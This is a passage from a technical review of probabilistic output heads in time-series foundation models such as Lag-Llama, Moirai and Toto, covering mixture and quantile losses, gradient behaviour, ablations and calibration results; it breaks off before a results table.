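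Achour and colleagues point to size as a reason, because Lag-Llama has 2.5 million parameters and the other foundation models in the study have between 46 and 500 million. The larger models for which they list the amount of training data also had far more of it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data. Input length may also matter. For the electricity data, Lag-Llama received 512 past values, sixteen times the length it was trained on, and the paper does not mention the adjustment that Lag-Llama's developers recommend for longer inputs.

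The coverage figures therefore can't be used to judge the scale and degrees of freedom that the head predicts. Achour and colleagues list their use of point forecasts as a limitation and suggest conformalized quantile regression as an improvement. That method widens or narrows a model's own quantiles according to past errors, so the size of the correction would show how far off the original intervals were. The intervals would also still vary with the situation, whereas split conformal prediction gives a quiet night and a volatile afternoon intervals of the same width.

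Work on this kind of correction is at an early stage. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes three related conformal methods, one of which recentres intervals by estimating the forecast's recent bias. They were designed for other forecasting models, and the survey states that nobody has evaluated them on foundation models.

There is very little direct evidence on the calibration of Lag-Llama's Student's t intervals. Its developers published CRPS values and a few plots, and the conformal study replaced the model's intervals with conformal ones. Neither is a reason to assume that the model's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes on a new series.

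### Advice on context length and fine-tuning

The developers' model card, *Lag-Llama* (2024), recommends testing the model on one's own data before relying on it. For zero-shot use, it advises trying several context lengths, starting from the 32 steps used in training. Accuracy usually improves with a longer context, up to a point that depends on the data. For contexts above 32 steps, the card recommends scaling the rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which represents the distance between time steps in the transformer. The scaling fits the longer context into the range of positions used in training.

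The card expects the best results from fine-tuning, and better ones with more data. It suggests tuning the context length between 32 and 1,024 steps and the learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.01. It also strongly recommends holding out part of the data and stopping once the loss on that part has not improved for 50 epochs. (In the paper, an epoch is only 100 randomly chosen windows.)

Fine-tuning could improve the intervals as well as the centre, because training on the NLL adjusts the scale to the errors on the new series. It could also make the intervals too narrow if the model starts to memorize a short history, as happened with the large networks that Jordahn and colleagues trained. The held-out data guard against this, but in the Lag-Llama paper's setup they are a single forecast window per series.

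A user can check the result by counting how many later outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. With 400 independent outcomes, the standard error of the measured coverage is 1.5 percentage points. Errors at successive steps of one forecast tend to go in the same direction, so a reliable check needs many separate forecast dates and should measure coverage separately for short and long horizons.

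## Moirai, from a mixture of distributions to quantiles

Lag-Llama uses one symmetric distribution for every series. Moirai, a family of foundation models from Salesforce, started with a more flexible head and later switched from predicting distributions to predicting quantiles. Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the first version in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, with three sizes from 14 to 311 million parameters. They argued that no simple distribution chosen in advance can suit all the series a universal forecaster must handle.

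The backbone is a masked encoder, a transformer that splits a series into patches and replaces each future patch with a learned placeholder. It computes features for all future patches in a single pass. For each future value, the head outputs a mixture of four distributions.

### Four components and their weights

| Component | Intended for | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Series in general | Location, scale, degrees of freedom (at least 2) |
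| Log-normal | Right-skewed data, common in economics and nature | Centre and spread of the logarithm |
| Negative binomial | Counts | Two shape parameters |
| Low-variance normal | Predictions made with high confidence | Location only, with the scale fixed at 0.001 |

The density of the mixture is a weighted sum of the four densities:

$$f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,f_i(y),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

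The raw outputs $a_i$ can take any value, and the softmax on the right turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. With eight distribution parameters and four weights, the head produces 12 numbers for each future value, or 384 for a patch of 32 values.

Including a log-normal component, which covers only positive values, does not keep the mixture's sales forecasts above zero. The Student's t component covers the whole number line, so the mixture gives some probability to negative sales whenever that component has any weight. The model also shifts each series so that zero represents its recent average, so the log-normal component starts at that average rather than at zero sales. The log-normal component can still make the forecast's right tail longer than its left, which a single Student's t cannot do.

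### The mixture likelihood

Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the whole mixture, added up over the forecast horizon. For one value it is

$$L=-\ln\sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,f_i(y)$$

The logarithm is outside the sum, so the components compete to explain each outcome. Differentiating with respect to a parameter $\theta_i$ of one component gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}=r_i\,\frac{\partial\big(-\ln f_i(y)\big)}{\partial\theta_i},\qquad r_i=\frac{w_i f_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j f_j(y)}$$

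Each component receives its ordinary NLL gradient, multiplied by its share $r_i$ of the mixture density at the outcome. The gradient for the raw weight $a_i$ is $w_i-r_i$, so training raises $a_i$ when $r_i$ exceeds the component's current weight $w_i$.

Suppose the greengrocer's shop sometimes closes without warning, and zero sales correspond to −1 in normalized units. The head gives a weight of 0.8 to a Student's t with location 0, scale 1 and three degrees of freedom, and 0.2 to the narrow normal at −1. If the shop closes, the narrow normal accounts for 99.8% of the density and the loss is −4.4. If the outcome is −0.99, it is ten standard deviations from the narrow normal, which then contributes practically nothing, and the loss rises to 1.8. The loss is thus much lower for an exact hit than for a near miss, which suits series with many repeated values.

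To forecast each step, the model picks a component at random according to the weights and draws a value from it, typically 100 times. The median of the draws is the point forecast. The model produces the distributions for all steps in one pass, so the draws for one step do not depend on those for another. Unlike DeepAR's sample paths, they therefore do not capture how steps vary together, which is needed to estimate the distribution of a weekly total.

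### The 2024 comparison with a single Student's t

Woo and colleagues tested the mixture by training the smallest Moirai with a single Student's t head instead. On the Monash benchmark, a collection of 29 public datasets, the mean absolute error relative to a naive forecast rose 13%, from 0.655 to 0.740. Other changes increased the error more, such as pretraining on a smaller, less varied collection of series, which raised it to 0.809.

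This test evaluated point forecasts on datasets whose earlier values were in the pretraining data. For the predicted distributions, Woo and colleagues showed a plot of hourly road traffic in which the symmetric Student's t gave an unsuitable interval around a peak. They did not report how changing the head affected the CRPS or coverage.

A separate experiment scored 95% intervals, comparing Moirai, without further training, with models trained on each of six other datasets. The score was the interval's width plus 40 times the distance of any miss. The largest Moirai scored best on three datasets, and a trained model with a Student's t head scored best on each of the other three. The result is not evidence for either head, because the models also differed in backbone and training data.

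### The reasons for dropping the mixture

*Moirai-MoE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the mixture head but changed the backbone to a decoder-only transformer, like Lag-Llama's. It also added a "mixture of experts", a set of 32 alternative subnetworks in each layer, of which every token uses two. This is unrelated to the mixture in the output distribution. On ten datasets outside its pretraining data, the larger Moirai-MoE had an average CRPS of 0.478 relative to a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The best competing foundation model, Google's TimesFM, scored 0.488, so a mixture head was compatible with leading results in late 2024.

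*Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) then replaced the mixture with the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9, trained on the pinball loss. (Toto, another model family, underwent a similar change.) They wrote that the mixture had been less effective in practice and had made the model and its training considerably more complex. They also argued that training on the NLL can lead to variance collapse, variance explosion or unstable gradients under outliers. The pinball loss, by contrast, directly trains the quantiles that users plan with, such as the 0.9 quantile for capacity.

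Collapse is a more serious risk for a mixture than for a single distribution. A single Student's t collapses onto a repeated value only when that value makes up most of the outcomes. In a mixture, the Student's t can shrink onto the repeated value while another component covers the rest. If a share $p$ of outcomes has exactly that value, the average loss falls roughly as $p\ln\sigma$ as the Student's t scale $\sigma$ shrinks, so any positive share is enough for collapse. Fixing the scale of the narrow normal protects that component but not the Student's t. Explosion is also plausible, because the scale can grow wherever the network fits poorly, as it did in the sine-curve experiment.

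The argument about outliers is weaker for this head, because the Student's t component has almost all of the density far from the centre, and its gradient shrinks as the error grows. The largest gradients can instead come from outcomes very close to the centre of a narrow component. When an outcome is 0.001 from the centre of the narrow normal in the example above, the gradient with respect to that normal's location parameter is about 1,000. With the pinball loss, the gradient for each decile is always between −0.9 and 0.9.

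### From nine quantiles to 81 and back

A quantile head creates a new problem for autoregressive forecasting, because it outputs nine numbers where the model's input has room for one. Feeding back only the median would discard the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues therefore use autoregressive multi-quantile decoding:

1. The model predicts nine deciles for the first step from the known history.
2. It makes nine copies of the history and adds a different decile to each.
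3. From each copy it predicts nine deciles for the next step, which gives 81 candidates.
4. The nine deciles of these 81 candidates become the forecast for that step, and the procedure repeats from the second point.

Suppose today's demand is 100 kilograms and each day's demand equals the previous day's plus a normally distributed change with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A model that predicts the next day's distribution perfectly gives deciles from 87.2 to 112.8. For the second day, it gives deciles from 100 to 125.6 for the copy of the history that ends in 112.8, and from 74.4 to 100 for the copy that ends in 87.2. The 0.9 quantile of all 81 candidates is the ninth highest, 113.7. The table continues this calculation and compares the results with the true 0.9 quantile.

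| Days ahead | True 0.9 quantile | Multi-quantile decoding | Feeding back the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 |
| 2 | 118.1 | 113.7 | 112.8 |
| 3 | 122.2 | 115.5 | 112.8 |
| 5 | 128.7 | 115.5 | 112.8 |

The decoding is better than feeding back the median, but in this example its intervals stop widening after the third day. The nine deciles have a standard deviation of 7.7 kilograms, compared with 10 for the full distribution, because none of them lies below the 10th percentile or above the 90th. Each round of expansion and collapse loses that part of the spread again. By the fifth day, the stated 80% interval covers 51% of outcomes, compared with 43% when only the median is fed back. Sampling from a density avoids this problem because some draws come from the tails.

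This example uses one round per day, which exaggerates the effect. Moirai 2.0 predicts several patches in each pass (multi-token prediction), so a typical forecast needs few rounds or none. The weakness should matter most at long horizons, and Moirai 2.0 does rank lower there. It ranked 4th among foundation models by point error on the GIFT-Eval benchmark at short horizons, 6th at medium and 8th at long. Less accurate medians could also explain that decline.

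### Which changes produced the improvement

Liu and colleagues started with the smallest Moirai 1.0 and added one change at a time until they reached Moirai 2.0. The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which evaluates point forecasts, and the CRPS. Both are relative to a seasonal naive forecast on GIFT-Eval, and the percentages compare each row with the one above it.

| Added change | MASE | Change | CRPS | Change |
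|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small | 0.946 | – | 0.650 | – |
| Decoder-only backbone | 0.929 | −1.8% | 0.647 | −0.5% |
| New pretraining data | 0.850 | −8.5% | 0.580 | −10.3% |
| Quantile head and pinball loss | 0.744 | −12.5% | 0.553 | −4.7% |
| Multi-quantile decoding | 0.736 | −1.1% | 0.533 | −3.6% |
| Random masking of inputs | 0.772 | +4.9% | 0.560 | +5.1% |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.739 | −4.3% | 0.527 | −5.9% |
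| Larger output layer (Moirai 2.0) | 0.728 | −1.5% | 0.516 | −2.1% |

By Liu and colleagues' own figures, the switch to quantiles accounts for 49% of the total reduction in MASE and 20% of the reduction in CRPS, and the new data for 36% and 50%. The decoder-only backbone and multi-quantile decoding together account for 12% and 17%, although Liu and colleagues credit them with most of the gain in the abstract and conclusion. Salesforce's release post, *Introducing Moirai 2.0*, is closer to the figures, since it attributes the highest impact to the training objective and the way the model generates forecasts.

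This kind of ablation can undervalue a change that makes later ones possible, and multi-quantile decoding does need an autoregressive backbone. But the backbone's small direct effect agrees with the Moirai-MoE experiments. There, switching to an autoregressive backbone while keeping the mixture head reduced the relative error on the Monash datasets from 0.78 to 0.75. Adding the experts and using a single patch size reduced it further, to 0.65.

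The new data improved the CRPS most, but part of that gain may not carry over to other series because the corpus includes the training portions of GIFT-Eval's datasets. It also includes about 30 million artificial series made by blending real ones.

Switching to the quantile head improved the point forecasts much more than the CRPS, which is surprising given that Liu and colleagues chose the pinball loss partly because it matches the CRPS. Noise in the median of 100 draws cannot explain this, since it would raise the absolute error by only about 0.8% if errors were normal. More accurate locations are the more likely cause. This would fit the evidence that likelihood training can make a normal head's location less accurate, and the pinball loss at the 0.5 level trains the median directly.

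The step also changed the family of distributions, the loss, and probably what the model feeds back at long horizons, all at once. Liu and colleagues did not train the mixture head on the CRPS, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the mixture, and they did not include a single Student's t. Their results support the quantile head over this mixture trained by NLL, at least for the central 80% of the distribution, but they do not show that distribution heads are worse in general. The table gives one result per variant and does not report variation between training runs, so differences of 1% or 2% may be noise.

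Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, provide some outside support for Moirai 2.0 as a whole. In their initial tests on electricity prices, it did considerably better than Moirai 1 and Moirai-MoE, which they left out of the final comparison.

### What nine deciles leave out

The benchmark does not measure what Moirai 2.0 lost in the tails. It approximates the full CRPS from the nine deciles, as Woo and colleagues already did when they tested Moirai 1.0, so a forecast with excellent tails and one with no tails can get the same score.

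The widest interval that nine deciles provide is 80%. The interval score from the Moirai 1.0 experiments uses the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles, so a user could not compute it from the new head's outputs. Those outputs also lack the 0.05 and 0.95 price quantiles that one of Lipiecki and Weron's battery-trading strategies uses at its 90% setting.

Guessing the tails from the deciles is risky. Suppose a normal forecast of strawberry demand has location 100 and scale 20, and a Student's t forecast has the same location, a scale of 15.65 and three degrees of freedom. Their 0.9 quantiles are both 125.6 kilograms, and their other deciles differ by at most about 1.5 kilograms. But the 0.999 quantile is 162 kilograms for the normal and 260 for the Student's t. A user who sees only the deciles learns that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding 125.6 kilograms, but not how far it might exceed that amount.

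Without a density, we also can't compute an NLL to compare with other models' or a tail probability, which the GluonTS paper used with DeepAR to detect anomalies. The deciles don't determine the mean either, because it depends on how far the distribution extends below the first decile and above the ninth. They can be used to check calibration, but only at the levels the head predicts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) checks calibration this way for models with either kind of head.

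According to Lipiecki and Weron, multi-quantile decoding increases the resolution of Moirai 2.0's forecasts, because users can take other quantiles from the larger set of candidates. This does not recover the tails. The first pass has no expansion, so it yields only the nine deciles. In the strawberry example, the highest of the 81 candidates for the second day is 125.6 kilograms, below the true 0.99 quantile of 132.9 kilograms.

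A finer grid of quantiles would recover some of the missing information about the tails. Chronos-2, Amazon's 2025 foundation model, also has a quantile head, but it predicts 21 levels, including 0.01 and 0.99, which its developers added to represent the tails better. Users can read a 98% interval directly from its output, but estimating more extreme quantiles requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

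## Toto, from a mixture of Student's t distributions to quantiles

Toto is a family of foundation models from Datadog, a company whose software monitors computer systems. Like Moirai, it started with a mixture head and later switched to predicting the nine deciles. Datadog's researchers had found that the mixture worked well in the first version but became unstable when they trained larger models on more varied data.

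### Forecasting server and application metrics

*This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025) introduced Toto 1.0 to forecast metrics such as memory use, processor load, response times and error counts. Operators use these forecasts to see when a resource will run out and to detect unusual values. A large monitoring system produces millions or billions of series, too many to train a model on each, so the forecasts have to be zero-shot.

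A count of failed requests can stay at zero for hours and then reach thousands within a minute. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called BOOM from about 350 million observations of Datadog's own systems and compared its statistics with those of GIFT-Eval. The BOOM series tended to have longer constant stretches, more skew, less regular cycles and more changes in level.

Such changes make it hard to put a series on a common scale. Suppose a metric varies by about 1 around a level of 10, then jumps to 10,000 and stays there for an equally long time. The standard deviation of the whole series is about 5,000, and dividing by it would shrink the early variation to 0.0002. Toto 1.0 instead uses causal scaling, which normalizes each patch of 64 values with statistics from that patch and earlier ones:

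$$\tilde x = \frac{x-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t+0.1}}$$

Here $m_t$ and $v_t$ are the mean and variance of all values up to the end of the patch. The early part of the series then keeps a variation of about 1, so the head doesn't need an extremely small scale to describe it. The added 0.1 prevents division by zero on constant stretches.

### Twenty-four distributions for each time step

The backbone is a decoder-only transformer, and the whole model has 151 million parameters. For each time step, the head outputs a mixture of 24 Student's t distributions:

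$$f(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{24}\pi_k\,T(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k,\nu_k)$$

The head computes the weights $\pi_k$ with a softmax, the locations with a linear layer, and the scales with a softplus. It computes the degrees of freedom as two plus a softplus, which keeps them above two, so every component has a finite variance. The head outputs 96 numbers per time step, compared with 12 for Moirai's mixture.

Cohen and colleagues first considered mixtures of normal distributions, which can approximate any density, but extreme outliers in their data made training numerically unstable. So they used Student's t components, which limit the influence of outliers.

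An automated search chose 24 mixture components from 8, 16, 24 and 32. The search minimized the mean absolute error of forecasts on Datadog's data, so the number of components was chosen for point accuracy rather than calibration.

Toto 1.0 forecasts by autoregressive sampling, one patch at a time. On the benchmarks, Cohen and colleagues drew 256 paths and used their median as the point forecast.

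### The Cauchy term in the loss

A mixture trained only on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) can degenerate. One component may shrink onto a single value, or several may end up describing the same outcomes. To make training more stable, Cohen and colleagues added a second term:

$$L = 0.57\,L_{\text{NLL}} + 0.43\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{y-\hat y}{0.1}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the mean of the mixture. The second term is the Cauchy loss, which grows only logarithmically for large errors. It is 3.9 for an error of 1 in normalized units and 8.5 for an error of 10. Apart from a constant, the term equals the NLL of a Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom and a fixed scale of 0.14. Because the scale is fixed, the network can lower the term only by improving the mean.

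The two terms also distribute their gradients differently. Under the NLL, a component learns from an outcome in proportion to its share of the density there, so a component far from the data learns little. The Cauchy term depends on the mean, $\hat y=\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k$, and its gradient for the location $\mu_k$ is

$$-\pi_k\,\frac{2e}{e^2+2\delta^2},\qquad e=y-\hat y,\quad \delta=0.1$$

A misplaced component with substantial weight therefore still receives a correction. This fits Cohen and colleagues' conjecture that the term steers the mixture away from degenerate solutions. However, the term does not depend on the components' scales, so it cannot directly stop a component from shrinking onto a repeated value.

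The Cauchy term can also distort forecasts of skewed data. Suppose a normalized metric is 0 in 90% of minutes and 1 in the rest. Its mean is 0.1, but the Cauchy term is lowest when the predicted mean is about 0.002. The combined loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and on such data it favours mixtures whose mean is too close to the most common value.

### The ablations and their yardstick

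Cohen and colleagues tested the parts of the model by changing one at a time and training each version for 75,000 steps, a little over half the full training run. They compared the lowest NLL each version reached on held-out Datadog data.

| Change | Increase in NLL |
|---|---|
| Causal scaling replaced by global scaling | 27.3% |
| Mixture replaced by a single Student's t | 27.2% |
| Cauchy term removed | 11.1% |
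| Attention between related series removed | 1.6% |

The experiment compared the mixture head only with a single Student's t distribution, so it does not show whether a mixture is better than quantiles. Removing the Cauchy term from the loss made the NLL worse, even though the model then trained on the NLL alone, so the term's benefit for training evidently outweighed the distortion it introduced.

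Evaluation by NLL favours a flexible density head. Suppose half of a metric's values exactly repeat the previous value, and a narrow mixture component covers these repeats. Shrinking that component's scale from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the average NLL by about 1.15 but changes the CRPS by less than 0.01. A single Student's t gains from such shrinking only when repeats make up most of the values. Part of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from repeated values, where extra precision has little practical use.

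The percentages are also hard to interpret because the NLL has no natural zero. If the full model's NLL were 1.0, an increase of 27.2% would be 0.272. Multiplying all the data by ten would add about 2.3 to both models' NLL, and the same difference would be an increase of about 8%. Cohen and colleagues give no absolute values for the ablation. They write that the mixture improved both point and probabilistic forecasts, but the NLL depends on both, so it doesn't show how much each improved.

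The full model did well on other scores. On BOOM, its CRPS was 0.375 times that of a seasonal naive forecast. The next best was a version of Moirai 1.0, which also has a mixture head, at 0.428. The best Chronos-Bolt model, which predicts quantiles, scored 0.451. But 43% of Toto's training data came from Datadog's production systems. BOOM comes from a separate test environment at the same company, so the benchmark was closer to Toto's training data than to its competitors'.

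On nearly constant series, which Cohen and colleagues evaluated separately, the released Toto model and the smallest Moirai both had a mean absolute error of 0.001, but Toto's CRPS was 0.025 and Moirai's was 0.009. Toto's intervals were too wide on at least some of these series, the opposite of collapse. Cohen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the many large anomalies in Toto's training data.

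### Small scales and unstable training

In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) describe five models with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They replaced the mixture with quantiles because it became numerically unstable at large activations. The mixture also diverged when predictions approached zero, "due to the variance term in its normalization".

The problem is more likely a predicted scale near zero than a predicted location near zero. The scale is in the denominator of the density's normalizing constant, so the density at the centre grows without limit as the scale shrinks. A location near zero is harmless by itself, because a Student's t density depends on the location only through its distance from the outcome. The two often occur together, since an idle metric that stays at zero has both a location and a best-fitting scale close to zero.

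The table shows the effect for one component with three degrees of freedom. The last column gives the gradient with respect to the softplus input when the outcome is exactly at the centre.

| Scale | Density at the centre | Largest location gradient | Gradient for the raw scale output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 115 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 3,676 | 11,547 | 1.0 |

Each exact prediction lowers the raw scale output, and the gradient that lowers it does not weaken as the scale shrinks. Softplus is nearly exponential for very negative inputs, so each time the raw output falls by 2.3, the scale shrinks to a tenth and the largest possible location gradient grows tenfold. If the metric then moves slightly, an error of less than 0.001 can produce a gradient in the thousands.

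Toto 1.0 has a minimum for the softplus output, but it is only about 0.0000001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Even if this number is the squared scale, as the printed density formula implies, the scale can fall to 0.00035 and the location gradient can reach 3,300. Once the softplus output falls below this minimum, the gradient for the raw output is zero, so later forecast errors cannot directly widen the component.

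Large activations make these problems worse. The gradient for a weight in the last layer is the gradient for the output multiplied by a feature from the backbone, so one step of plain gradient descent moves the predicted location by an amount proportional to the squared size of the features. A large negative raw output can also make the scale tiny in a single step.

If such a step moves the location far from the data, the loss gives only a weak gradient to bring it back. With a scale of 1 and three degrees of freedom, an error of 1,000 gives a location gradient of only 0.004, and the Cauchy term for the mean has a gradient of 0.002 at that distance. Student's t is robust to outliers in the data because very large errors produce small gradients, but this also weakens the correction when the prediction is far off.

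Normal heads have a related problem when a large network memorizes its training data and the predicted scale collapses. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) argues for additional regularization of the precision, $1/\sigma^2$, to prevent this instability. Khwaja and colleagues do not report trying that or a larger minimum scale, and they publish no loss curves from the failed runs. Their explanation is consistent with the mathematics, but it does not show that a density head cannot work at this size.

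Earlier experiments offer little guidance for models with billions of parameters. *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models* (2024) used a single Student's t head, and *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) used a mixture of Student's t distributions. Both studied models with up to about 100 million parameters. The largest Moirai 1.0 model, also with a mixture head, had 311 million. The two largest versions of Toto 2.0 have 1 billion and 2.5 billion.

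### The gradient of the pinball loss

For a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the gradient of the pinball loss is $-\tau$ when the outcome is above $q$ and $1-\tau$ when it is below, so it depends on the direction of the error but not its size. The table compares it with the location gradients of two other losses, both with a scale of 1.

| Error | Normal NLL | Student's t NLL, three degrees of freedom | Pinball loss at the median |
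|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The gradient of the pinball loss is not divided by a predicted scale, so a narrow forecast cannot make it explode. It also stays the same size when a prediction is far off. Its disadvantage is that it does not shrink as the forecast gets close to the outcome, so the step size has to come from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

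Khwaja and colleagues therefore changed the optimizer too. Toto 1.0 used AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. They argue that this works less well when the loss gradients take only a few fixed sizes. Toto 2.0 uses NorMuon for the weight matrices inside the network. NorMuon combines recent gradients into one update for a whole matrix, makes that update about equally strong in all directions, and then evens out its size across neurons.

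The argument is plausible but incomplete. Khwaja and colleagues illustrate it with squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the error, but the head they replaced used Student's t. Errors of 0.3 and 10 have almost the same gradient under the Student's t in the table.

Averaging over many outcomes also restores some of the missing information, because the average pinball gradient is the share of outcomes below the predicted quantile minus the quantile's level. If 30% of outcomes fall below a predicted 0.1 quantile, the average gradient is 0.2, and it approaches zero as the quantile becomes calibrated. Inside the network, each gradient is also multiplied by weights and features, so it can take many more than two values. Toto 2.0 still uses AdamW for the output layers, where the pinball gradients enter the network. Khwaja and colleagues call their account one possible explanation for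 AdamW's weaker performance and give no figures comparing the two optimizers.

### Benchmark results and the other changes

The next table gives average ranks by CRPS among the models on each benchmark, where lower is better. For comparison, it includes Chronos-2, which also has a quantile head.

| Model | Parameters | BOOM | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | 2.5 billion | 3.88 | 20.3 |
| Toto 2.0 | 1 billion | 3.96 | 21.1 |
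| Toto 2.0 | 313 million | 4.26 | 21.4 |
| Toto 2.0 | 22 million | 5.53 | 26.8 |
| Toto 2.0 | 4 million | 7.17 | – |
| Toto 1.0 | 151 million | 6.94 | 35.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 120 million | 7.39 | 23.5 |

The release post by Khwaja, Woo and colleagues, also titled *Toto 2.0*, gives slightly lower GIFT-Eval ranks, such as 19.5 for the largest model and 33.9 for Toto 1.0. An average rank depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, which may explain the difference. On TIME, a benchmark of datasets chosen because earlier models were unlikely to have trained on them, the largest Toto 2.0 model had an average rank of 3.43, compared with 4.03 for Chronos-2.

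The 22-million-parameter model outranked Toto 1.0, which has about seven times as many parameters, so size alone cannot explain the improvement. The change of output head may have contributed, but it was only one of many changes.

| | Toto 1.0 | Toto 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 24 Student's t distributions | Nine deciles |
| Loss | NLL and Cauchy loss | Pinball loss |
| Forecasting | One patch at a time, from samples | Usually the whole horizon in one pass |
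| Patch length | 64 | 32 |
| Normalization | Causal scaling | Causal scaling, then arcsinh |
| Input and output layers | Linear | Two-layer networks |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Mainly NorMuon |
| Pretraining data | 2.36 trillion points, about a quarter public | 3.40 or 5.04 trillion points, none public |
| Tuning target | Point error on Datadog data | Point error and CRPS on GIFT-Eval validation data |

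Khwaja and colleagues report no experiment that changes only the head. All five sizes of Toto 2.0 use quantiles, so comparisons between them do not isolate its effect either. One-pass forecasting alone could account for much of the gain, because it prevents errors from accumulating between patches. The new tuning target may have helped on GIFT-Eval in particular, but it cannot explain the lead on TIME as directly.

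The changes to arcsinh scaling and quantile outputs also work better together. Arcsinh is almost linear near zero and logarithmic for large values, so a normalized value of 1,000 becomes 7.6. To return to the original units, the model applies the inverse function to each predicted quantile, and the 0.9 quantile remains the 0.9 quantile. A Student's t distribution on the transformed scale would have an infinite mean in the original units, as it does when a head predicts logarithms. Toto 1.0's Cauchy term requires a finite mean, so it would have to apply on the transformed scale. The result of even an experiment that swapped only the head would therefore depend on the normalization.

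The benchmarks favour a quantile head, much as the NLL favours a density head. GIFT-Eval, for example, approximates the CRPS from the same nine deciles that Toto 2.0 learns to predict. Khwaja and colleagues also say that quantile heads are well calibrated, but give no coverage figures.

Newer models have kept the quantile head. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) introduced the ci-proto models, which also predict nine deciles and train on the pinball loss. In a November 2026 comparison that included Toto 1.0 and 2.0, the largest ci-proto model had the lowest errors on fev-bench, a benchmark with 100 forecasting tasks.

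### Long horizons and high quantiles

For horizons beyond about 768 steps, Khwaja and colleagues recommend forecasting in blocks and feeding back only the median forecast after each one. This reduces drift, but later intervals may be too narrow because the median, unlike Toto 1.0's sample paths, does not carry uncertainty forward. The test of Toto 2.0 on horizons of up to 8,192 steps measured how well forecasts followed artificial wave patterns, not coverage. According to the release post, classical methods are still better at keeping their uncertainty calibrated as the horizon grows.

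Operators also often need quantiles above 0.9. If an operator sets each hour's capacity to the predicted 0.9 quantile of demand, demand will exceed capacity in one hour out of ten even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to fixed quantile grids in *CENTILE*. Their model forecasts computing-job runtimes and network traffic with a mixture of Student's t distributions, again with more than two degrees of freedom. It estimates any quantile from random draws, so an operator can choose a higher quantile without retraining the model. When they replayed recorded traffic from a national internet provider and set capacity from these quantiles, demand exceeded capacity about half as often as under the provider's existing rule, with similar excess capacity.

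The CENTILE model that predicts job runtimes shows that Student's t mixtures remain practical for this kind of data in small models. It has only 1.3 million parameters, so it is not evidence against the instability that Khwaja and colleagues saw in much larger models. *TailDART* (2026), a foundation model for financial series, also offers Student's t heads and mixtures of them.

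## Normal, Student's t, mixture and quantile heads on the same models

In Moirai and Toto, the output head changed along with many other parts of the model, so their benchmark results cannot isolate the head's effect. In their calibration study, Adler and colleagues kept the backbones of five pretrained foundation models fixed and trained four kinds of head on each one with the same data. Student's t, mixture and quantile heads were about equally well calibrated, while the normal heads' intervals were consistently too wide.

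The five models were Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, all of which have quantile heads by default. The two baselines were ARIMA, a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors, with normally distributed uncertainty, and N-BEATS, a neural network that Adler and colleagues trained on each dataset separately.

### Measuring the direction of miscalibration

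Because the PCE cannot tell overconfidence from underconfidence, Adler and colleagues added the centered calibration error (CCE), which compares stated and actual coverage for four intervals:

$$\mathrm{CCE}=\frac14\sum_{s\in\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}}\big(s-\text{coverage}_s\big)$$

A positive CCE means overconfidence and a negative CCE means underconfidence. A normal forecast with the correct location has a CCE of 0.22 if its scale is half the true scale and −0.25 if its scale is double the true scale.

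Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the CCE. If 3% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.1 quantile and 17% fall above the 0.9 quantile, the 80% interval still covers exactly 80% of outcomes, although both quantiles are too low. The PCE counts both errors. It is always at least four ninths of the CCE's absolute value, and a PCE far above that minimum suggests that errors are cancelling in the CCE.

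For sharpness, the study uses the scaled interval width (SIW):

$$\mathrm{SIW}_s=\frac1H\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\frac{\hat q_{\text{high},t}-\hat q_{\text{low},t}}{y_{\text{high}}-y_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $T$ is the last observed time and $H$ is the horizon. For the 80% interval, the numerator is the distance between the predicted 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, and the denominator is the same distance for the observed values. The reported SIW is the average over the same four intervals. On pure noise, where the past contains no useful information, the right value is 1.

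### The original models against ARIMA and N-BEATS

The six test datasets contain hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales from the M5 competition, glucose readings every five minutes, heart rates during a breathing exercise, daily crime reports in New York and monthly counts of US patents. Every forecast covered 64 steps. As far as Adler and colleagues knew, none of the foundation models were trained on these data, except Moirai 2.0 and YingLong, which were trained on the M5 sales.

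The table gives the range for the five foundation models with their original heads, followed by the two baselines.

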